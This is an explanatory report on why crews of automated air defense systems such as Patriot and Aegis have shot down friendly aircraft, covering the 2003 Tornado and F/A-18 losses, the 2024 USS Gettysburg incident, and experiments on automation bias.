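# Why crews of automated air defense systems shoot down friendly aircraft: overtrust, poor understanding, lost awareness, time pressure and weak training

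## How an automated air defense system picks a target and fires

An automated air defense system links radars, computers and missile launchers to find objects in the sky, sort them into types and shoot them down with little human action. The US Army's Patriot is the best-known example. Work on it began in the 1960s and the first battalion formed in May 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Its designers meant it to shoot down enemy aircraft, but its main targets later became ballistic missiles, which climb in a high arc and then fall on their target.

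Crews sit at the controls partly to prevent friendly fire, which military reports call fratricide. They failed to prevent it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and again in 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the comparable Aegis system, shot down a Navy fighter. Explaining these failures requires knowing what the system had already done by the time the crews had to act, and which steps they could still stop.

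### The battery and its crew

A battery is the unit that fires the missiles. It has one radar, up to eight launchers, a generator truck, a set of radio masts and a control van. The radar antenna faces one sector of sky without rotating and steers its beam electronically. It can follow more than 100 potential targets at ranges beyond 100 kilometers. During a battle, the only people operating this equipment are in the van, typically three of them.

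Two of the three soldiers, the tactical control officer and the enlisted tactical control assistant, handle the engagement. They work at two consoles while the third soldier runs the communications equipment, according to *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early U.S. Army manual for the system. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) writes that the officer decides what a target is and whether to engage it, and the assistant helps with identification and fires the missile.

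The battalion, one level up, controls up to six batteries and has its own van with much the same layout. A tactical director and a tactical director assistant sit at the consoles. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an undated Army handbook, the directors talk to the brigade above them on one voice circuit to sort out identification, and their assistants use another to pass engagement orders.

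### One track, from radar to impact

When the radar picks up an object heading toward the battery, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, course and assigned label.

The first part of the label is the classification, which is the kind of object the computer takes it to be. The computer compares the object's flight with ranges of values that engineers have stored in advance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the inputs. A ballistic missile falls fast and steeply. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself, comes straight at the radar. A jet descending toward an airfield behind the radar may do the same for a while. The computer keeps updating the classification as the object moves. The Royal Air Force board that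 investigated the Tornado's loss thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had held fire a little longer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

Determining whose aircraft it has detected is a separate task, for which the system relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Ministry of Defence counts five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, is an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 is encrypted. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, mentions a newer one, Mode 5, in its account of a Patriot software version meant to improve identification in combat.

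A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. No reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may have failed or the battery may not have loaded the current codes. Patriot's software nonetheless treats the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics of a hostile missile, so how it classifies an object depends partly on whether it receives a reply. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile and the shot.

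The result appears on the consoles as an icon. Bertuccelli gives the colors as green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. The 1987 manual divides friendly tracks into "true," "assumed" and "special," but its only other categories are unknown and hostile. The computer also ranks the targets by urgency. Operators therefore see mostly the computer's conclusions, though they can query the system for a track's flight history and, if the links are working, ask other units such as radar aircraft.

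A person or the computer then decides whether to fire, depending on the mode. The control van sends a launch command by radio or fiber-optic cable, and the launcher loads guidance data into the missile and fires it. The Congressional Research Service puts a launcher's preparation time at under nine seconds. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and steers it toward the point where it is predicted to meet the target.

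How the missile finds its target at the end depends on the type. The older family, called PAC-2, carries a receiver but no radar transmitter. The ground radar illuminates the target, the missile picks up the reflection and sends what it measures back to the van, and the computer there works out the corrections, a method called track-via-missile. The warhead explodes near the target. The newer PAC-3 needs the ground radar only for the middle of its flight; it then switches to its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. (Popular accounts, including MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), give every Patriot interceptor its own radar, which is right only for the PAC-3.)

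A seeker homes on whatever it detects near the meeting point, which may not be the object the crew thought it was shooting at. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) explains that the missile that hit the F/A-18 searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and homed on the jet instead. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and much of what outsiders know about its crews comes from him.

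In Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle, the operator can still abort the missile after launch. This helps only if someone realizes the label was wrong before the missile, which flies faster than sound, reaches the aircraft.

### Who may order the shot

Patriot batteries belong to the Army, but the Air Force usually decides whether they may shoot. In 2003, an air operations center in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defense, while the Army's land commander in Kuwait kept operational command of the batteries.

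Engagement authority is the right to order or approve a shot. According to a U.S. Army (2020) field manual on air and missile defense, it passes from the area air defense commander, or a regional or sector deputy, to an Army fire control officer who sits beside that commander. This officer sends the order by voice or data link to the battalion or battery. The manual also says commanders should delegate the authority to the lowest level possible, so the two people in the van may decide more for themselves in some campaigns than in others.

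Commanders further limit when a crew may fire by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a direct order. Different statuses can apply to different kinds of target at the same time.

Self-defense is the major exception to this. The rules of engagement in 2003, which set out when and on what evidence a unit could fire, let a battery shoot at an anti-radiation missile without asking anyone. Once the system classified a target as an anti-radiation missile, the crew no longer needed the Air Force's permission to fire.

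### Semi-automatic, automatic and supervisory control

Patriot's computer can detect and classify targets and send the IFF challenge in both operating modes. In automatic mode it also fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator must give the command to fire.

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator orders it to. If an aircraft approaches a defended port and does not answer the IFF challenge, the computer classifies it, labels it and recommends a shot, and the tactical control officer decides whether to order the engagement. In automatic mode, if a ballistic missile is falling toward the port, the computer selects it as a target, chooses a launcher and fires unless an operator intervenes first. Bertuccelli uses the engineers' terms, calling the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception.

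In automatic mode, the crew's job is what researchers call supervisory control. The crew watches an automated process through a display and intervenes when it goes wrong, rather than performing the task itself. For example, an operator might halt a launch after noticing that a supposed missile has leveled off like an airplane. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who run them), Hawley (2007) calls supervisory control "effective" only when soldiers are actually the ultimate decision makers. Approving whatever the machine recommends doesn't meet that standard, so a crew can fall short of it in semi-automatic mode too.

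Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which to adjust the computer's engagement logic while it runs. They can mostly just let it proceed or stop it.

A crew can use different modes for different kinds of target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an Army manual under which crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, but typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic. When modes are split this way, a target's classification also determines how much human judgment goes into the decision to fire. If the computer mistakes a jet for a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, the manual-only rule meant to protect aircraft does not apply to it.

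The Army may no longer work this way. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the Army has stopped using automatic mode altogether because of past fratricides, although the system can still operate in it. This account is more recent and probably a better guide to current practice, but it does not include a date for the change or explain how crews now cope with the short timelines that made the mode attractive.

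### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

Those timelines come from ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. He estimates that detection takes about 20 seconds, checking and identifying the target 10 to 60 seconds, and selecting a launcher and loading its data another 20. These are a student's rough figures, but they suggest that a crew might get through the steps once in the time available and would fall behind if a dozen missiles arrived together. Even Hawley, a critic of automatic operation, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in that case.

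But Patriot's automatic mode is older than its missile defense role. Hawley asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the mode's engagement logic had come from, and the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard. This account of the mode's origin rests entirely on Hawley's recollection of that conversation, though it fits what he saw of the system in development.

Safeguard was the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it only briefly, in the 1970s. It was built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. A human authorized it to fire, and the computer controlled the rest of the battle. This design was reasonable because friendly fighters do not fly at the edge of space, so almost anything coming down through it would be a warhead. In a nuclear war, an occasional wrong shot would also do trivial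 harm compared with a miss.

Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly jets, helicopters and sometimes airliners. Studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Hawley says the Army's first guidance was to leave automatic mode off, but the mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. That guidance cannot have been firm for long, because under the 1987 manual operators chose either mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

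From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army had once advised against automatic mode, but it now seemed the natural way to run the system. As a result, the operators' job changed from controlling engagements to supervising a machine. Hawley writes that the Army and its contractors made this change gradually, over 25 years.

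### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" is confusing in accounts of the 2003 shootdowns because it has two unrelated meanings. In debates about weapons, it describes a machine that selects and fires on targets without human action. In air defense, it also describes a battery operating while cut off from its headquarters.

The RAF board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors in the Tornado's loss, meaning that the battery was operating without a direct link to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and had a limited picture of the airspace. In the board's account, the crew, not the computer, launched the missile.

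FlightGlobal, a trade publication, wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "operating in autonomous mode" and that this resulted in the misclassification. "Autonomous" here means isolated from outside communications, which is different from automatic mode, in which the computer fires by default. Whether or not a battery is isolated, it can run in automatic mode or in semi-automatic mode, where a person approves every shot. A better radio can fix the isolation, but preventing the computer from firing by default requires a separate change.

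### How Aegis differs

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, works in a similar way, with a powerful radar, computer tracks, IFF, and settings that range from manual to automatic. The main difference here is that more people operate it. In the ship's combat information center, some watchstanders identify air tracks, some talk to friendly aircraft, and others control the missiles. A tactical action officer runs the room, and the captain has the authority to fire but may delegate it.

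The ship's crew may also have radar data from other ships and aircraft. The U.S. Army describes a Navy network that pools this data in real time among selected Aegis ships, aircraft carriers and Hawkeye radar planes. A captain therefore usually has access to far more information than two soldiers in a van, but he gets most of it second-hand from watchstanders, who each see part of it and have to tell him in time.

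## What happened in the investigated shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, an RAF Tornado and an F/A-18, within eleven days in the spring of 2003, and the USS Gettysburg shot down a third in December 2024. Investigators have reconstructed all three cases, but their findings are only partly public. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the RAF inquiry into the Tornado. The Army classified its report on the F/A-18, so most of what outsiders know comes from Hawley, who studied the inquiry's documents. The Navy released its Gettysburg investigation with many of the conclusions blacked out.

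### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Tornado ZG710, a two-seat British jet, was flying home to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was the second aircraft of a pair in a larger coalition group. The crew ran their checks for entering Kuwaiti airspace and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait (11:48 p.m. Greenwich time), the pilot had just begun his descent.

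A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar picked up the Tornado, whose descent fit the stored values for an anti-radiation missile, and their display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. The interceptor hit the jet at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly, before either had started to eject.

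According to the Ministry of Defence summary, ground crew had checked the jet's Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the RAF board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any challenge during the mission. The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

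The battery could send Mode 4 IFF challenges throughout the engagement, but it had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes that coalition aircraft shared. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Their effect is hard to judge, because a power failure that stopped Mode 4 replies may well have stopped Mode 1 replies too.

The Tornado was flying at the speed and height that the published procedures required. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. A separate procedure covered aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

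This is the best documented of the three cases. The board had the jet's accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it exchanged information with the US Army's parallel investigations. The published summary does not include the battery's operating mode. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley writes as if batteries were generally running in automatic at the time.

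### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar. According to accounts at the time, the pilot was flying near Najaf in southern Iraq when his warning equipment indicated that a ground radar had locked on to him. He took it for an enemy radar and attacked. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

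The battery did not fire, so this case should not be counted as a Patriot shootdown. It is weak evidence that batteries treated friendly jets as threats more often than the two losses suggest, because a cockpit warning does not show what the crew on the ground believed or whether they were preparing to shoot.

### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

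On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare to engage, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby status was preventing a launch. The first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

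The interceptor was a PAC-3, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

Hawley gave two accounts of how the jet became the target. In his 2007 report, he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, the one given here, the system had applied that label to a false track, and the seeker happened upon the jet.

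The crew's chance of catching the mistake depended on which version is right. If the computer mislabeled the jet, the crew was looking at the track of a real aircraft and could have compared the label with its flight history or IFF reply. If the track was false, nobody had aimed at the jet, and checking the jet's identity would not have exposed the error. The crew would have had to question whether the missile was real, perhaps by asking whether any other radar had detected it. The 2017 version seems more likely to be right because it explains the event step by step, while the 2007 version is a single sentence in an introduction. But Hawley wrote the 2007 version much closer to his work on the case, so it could still be right.

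The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. It recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Hawley did not witness the shootdowns. He and his colleagues spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the inquiries, observing Patriot training, and interviewing people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defense center in Texas. He also had a stake in the explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. His sequence of events is specific and plausible, but outsiders have little to check it against while the Army's report remains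 classified.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew all of Patriot's engagement authority, including the right to fire in self-defense. A battery needed Air Force approval for every shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Its crews did not fire again, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

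### What "18 percent" means

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, which gives the 18 percent that people often quote as Patriot's fratricide rate. The figure mattered inside the Army: according to Hawley, it prompted Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, to ask for a study of how crews had performed. (Hawley's 2017 paper calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements," which cannot be right, since the crew that hit the Tornado was firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile.)

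Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is a very small sample. The standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent, so the result is compatible with a system that rarely hits friendly aircraft and with one that does so in about half its engagements. The interval also assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but conditions changed when commanders altered the launch procedure between the two shootdowns.

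The 18 percent is also a share of shots, not of friendly flights, so it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had launched ten times as many, and Patriot had engaged 90 of them while making the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but the danger to friendly pilots would have been the same.

A pilot would care more about the risk per flight. After the campaign, the US Air Force counted roughly 41,000 coalition sorties. Two losses in 41,000 is about one in 20,000, with an interval from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. This measure is also crude, because some of those aircraft never came within range of a Patriot, while others flew past several batteries in one trip. The ideal denominator would be the number of times a friendly aircraft crossed a battery's coverage, but neither published figure measures that.

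Both rates also leave out cases in which the system mislabeled an aircraft and nobody fired. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of such close calls in the 1991 Gulf War and says similar incidents occurred in later operational tests, but he gives no count. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in a short campaign with few enemy missiles, but the 2003 figures don't measure how often a crew given a wrong label will act on it.

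### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and directing air defense for the carrier's strike group. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles for more than a year. They had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to an Air Force Times account that draws on the Navy's investigation.

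The cruiser had rejoined the strike group only on 18 December. Investigators found that it had operated with the group on just seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched against Yemen on 21 December. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defense briefing for that night, but it did not reach every unit involved, and the commander responsible for air and missile defense had not fully approved it.

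Soon after the strike aircraft took off, the Gettysburg lost Link 16 for about three hours. Ships and jets use this radio network to share their positions. The Houthis then responded sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to raise concerns. A US official later told TWZ that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air.

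The cruiser's IFF equipment was also faulty. Watchstanders told investigators that the display sometimes showed stale replies, left out Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies with tracks from the Navy's shared radar network. The sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working.

As the jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's own helicopter was landing. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for the landing and restored it only shortly before it fired. The Hawkeye radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. But two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still on their way to the carrier. The cruiser's display marked them as "unknown," and the crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

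Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, the Gettysburg fired two Standard Missile-2 interceptors, one at each jet. Local time was about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December, which is why accounts give different dates. (TWZ puts the shooting shortly before 2 a.m., which does not fit the investigation's times.)

The crew of the leading jet saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. The pilot and the weapons officer ejected, and after his parachute opened, the pilot heard the missile explode. Rescuers recovered both, one with minor injuries.

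A second Super Hornet, which had taken fuel from the first a little earlier, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then the other missile turning toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, but he waited when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, shook the aircraft and fell into the sea. The crew landed safely on the carrier.

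Task & Purpose and The Washington Times (2025) describe the lost jet as returning from the strikes on Yemen, but the command in charge of the Navy's Atlantic air units told TWZ that the jet had been on a refueling mission. This fits the second crew's account of taking fuel from it.

The strike group's staff learned of the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track earlier displayed as an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and word spread that this might be friendly fire. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the attack. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

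An order at the end of those five minutes could not have saved the first jet, and the second missile had probably already missed. The delay was dangerous mainly because the ship could have fired again. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired at it.

The investigators treated this launch as a deliberate human decision, unlike the one that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. They wrote that the captain's choice to engage was "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, but also that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. In the accompanying press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup"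 on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. The release did not mention the IFF or Link 16, so it left out the equipment failures.

The Navy published the investigation in December 2025 with three others from the same deployment. This one was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. The aircrews' accounts are unusually full, partly because investigators verified and reprinted versions that someone had already posted on social media. The public has much less from the sailors in the cruiser's combat information center, whose reasoning matters more for explaining the shots.

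### Kuwait and Ukraine: cases still unresolved

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The incident looked like a much larger repeat of the 2003 shootdowns.

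But "air defenses" can include fighter aircraft. By 3 March, people familiar with the case said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads had hit the jets from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said a single Kuwaiti jet may have fired three missiles.

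These reports rest on anonymous sources describing an unfinished investigation. In June 2026 Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three pilots who claimed that their raid on a US base in Kuwait had confused the defenders into shooting down the F-15s. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit. Binnie (2026), reporting on the interview in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that the claim about a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated.

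*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That supports the view that a friendly force shot them down, but it does not establish which weapon was used or why. No final findings appear to be public. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, we can learn little from the case about crews supervising an automated battery, because the pilot would have chosen and attacked the targets himself. The case should not count as evidence about Patriot or similar systems unless investigators conclude that a ground battery was responsible.

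The Ukrainian case is even less certain. Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot on 26 August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack. A member of Ukraine's parliament said a Patriot battery had shot the jet down because of poor coordination. The authorities opened an inquiry, but it does not appear to have produced a public finding. A Patriot error is plausible, since the jet was chasing missiles through airspace that ground batteries were also defending. But an accident or debris from a missile the pilot had just destroyed could also explain the loss.

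## Overtrust in the machine's judgment

The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong label. The most common explanation is automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Hawley's team applied the term to the Patriot crews in its 2004 assessment, and later writers have mostly repeated that explanation. It fits some of the shootdowns better than others, and the experiments supporting it tested people who had never operated a missile battery.

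### Bias, complacency and obedience

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as firing at a jet because the computer has labeled it a missile. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Gettysburg's display sometimes left out friendly IFF replies without warning anyone. A sailor who took a missing reply to mean that the aircraft was not friendly, and checked no further, would make an error of omission.

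A complacent operator stops monitoring closely because the system is usually right, while an operator with automation bias may study the track carefully and still give the computer's label too much weight. The two problems often occur together, and Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) attributes monitoring failures to automation bias. The distinction still matters because measures that keep operators alert won't help someone who is already alert but trusts the label too much.

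An operator who doubts the label may also fire out of obedience, because the unit's procedures require it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures, not with a biased operator.

All of these look the same from outside, because in each case the computer recommends a shot and the crew takes it. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the operators looked at, what they believed and what their orders were. The public record of the 2003 shootdowns covers what the crews did far better than what they were thinking.

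Crews need calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability in the current situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the label "anti-radiation missile" is right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when the track is a lone object descending toward a friendly airfield. A crew that knows only the overall figure will trust the label far too much in that situation.

### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

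Hawley reports that when General Vane asked for the study of the 2003 crews, he was already worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation." The team reached much the same conclusion. That conclusion may still be right, but the researchers were looking for overtrust from the start.

Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture as one that emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He gives no citation for it, but he explains that several such quotations come from the Army's classified inquiry reports, so the words are probably the investigators' own. The same inquiry criticized developers and users for their "blind faith in technology."

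Hawley traces this faith partly to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scuds. A series of operational tests had found that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software and kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways of recognizing aircraft that do not answer an IFF challenge. After 1991 the Army's air defense units and trainers accepted this lack of urgency. The test findings never reached operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures, and crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

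The 1991 war was poor evidence for that belief, however many Scuds Patriot really hit. Firing at ballistic missiles taught the Army something about how the system handled them, but very little about how often it would mistake a jet for one. To learn that, the Army would have had to count the friendly aircraft that the system mislabeled when nobody fired.

Official guidance also encouraged reliance on the machine. An Army document from 2002 made automatic engagement the default way to fight, according to Kahn and colleagues, who contrast this with the Navy's handling of Aegis. Sailors on an Aegis ship can identify a track by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised having as many other units as possible examine any contact that did not reply. Yet it also told crews to assume the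 contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

The contrast makes it plausible that an organization can teach its people how much to trust a machine. But the two services also differ in crew size, available radar data and the threats they usually face, and both have shot down aircraft they should have spared. Two organizations and a handful of accidents are too few to separate the effect of culture from those differences.

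The many later accounts of Patriot's culture also add little independent evidence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes automation bias as pervasive in the Patriot community, but takes this from Hawley. Kahn and colleagues also rely on him for much of their case. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also states that humans kept the final decision to fire in both 2003 shootdowns, which doesn't fit Hawley's 2017 account of the F/A-18, in which the launcher fired by itself as soon as it was ready.

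### What the experiments found

Psychologists established the two types of error in the 1990s with flight simulators. The best-known paper, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, appeared in 1999. According to Horowitz and colleagues' summary of this work, volunteers with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems that the aid did not point out, and they trusted it over their own judgment even when their training suggested the plane might be at risk.

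In a later review, cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An air defense system that labels almost every track correctly gives its crew almost no practice in catching a wrong label, so each improvement in the software may make the remaining errors harder to catch.

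The largest experiment used a task closer to air defense. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a short list of identifying features to decide whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten scored rounds in which part of the airplane was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

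After the participant answered, a supposed teammate gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether this teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants switched 23 percent of the time when they had the chance. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI. Using a model, the researchers estimated a rate of 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Describing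 the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

These rates measure reliance, not overreliance, because they count switches from a wrong answer to a right one as well as the reverse. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to an aid that is supposed to be well tested, so the 25 percent peak doesn't show that people in the middle trust AI too much.

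The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They hypothesized that cadets might be more biased than the public because pressure to act quickly leads officers to delegate, cadets may overrate machines that promise accuracy, and few understand AI technically. They also considered the opposite hypothesis, that cadets might be less biased because the academy trains them to use such tools with care.

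The researchers measured this using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the airplane against a guide. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to follow wrong advice, and as "algorithm aversion" when someone did not follow correct advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
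| Followed wrong AI advice, model estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Contrary to the hypothesis that cadets would be more biased, they were less biased. The third row of the table better shows how often people followed the machine when it was wrong, because the second row also counts trials in which the advice was right. On either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often.

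Kahn and her coauthors had also expected cadets to show less aversion, and that prediction failed. But the 44 percent figure probably overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and AI advice came in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds would have included AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the analysis. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those rounds weren't rejecting advice.

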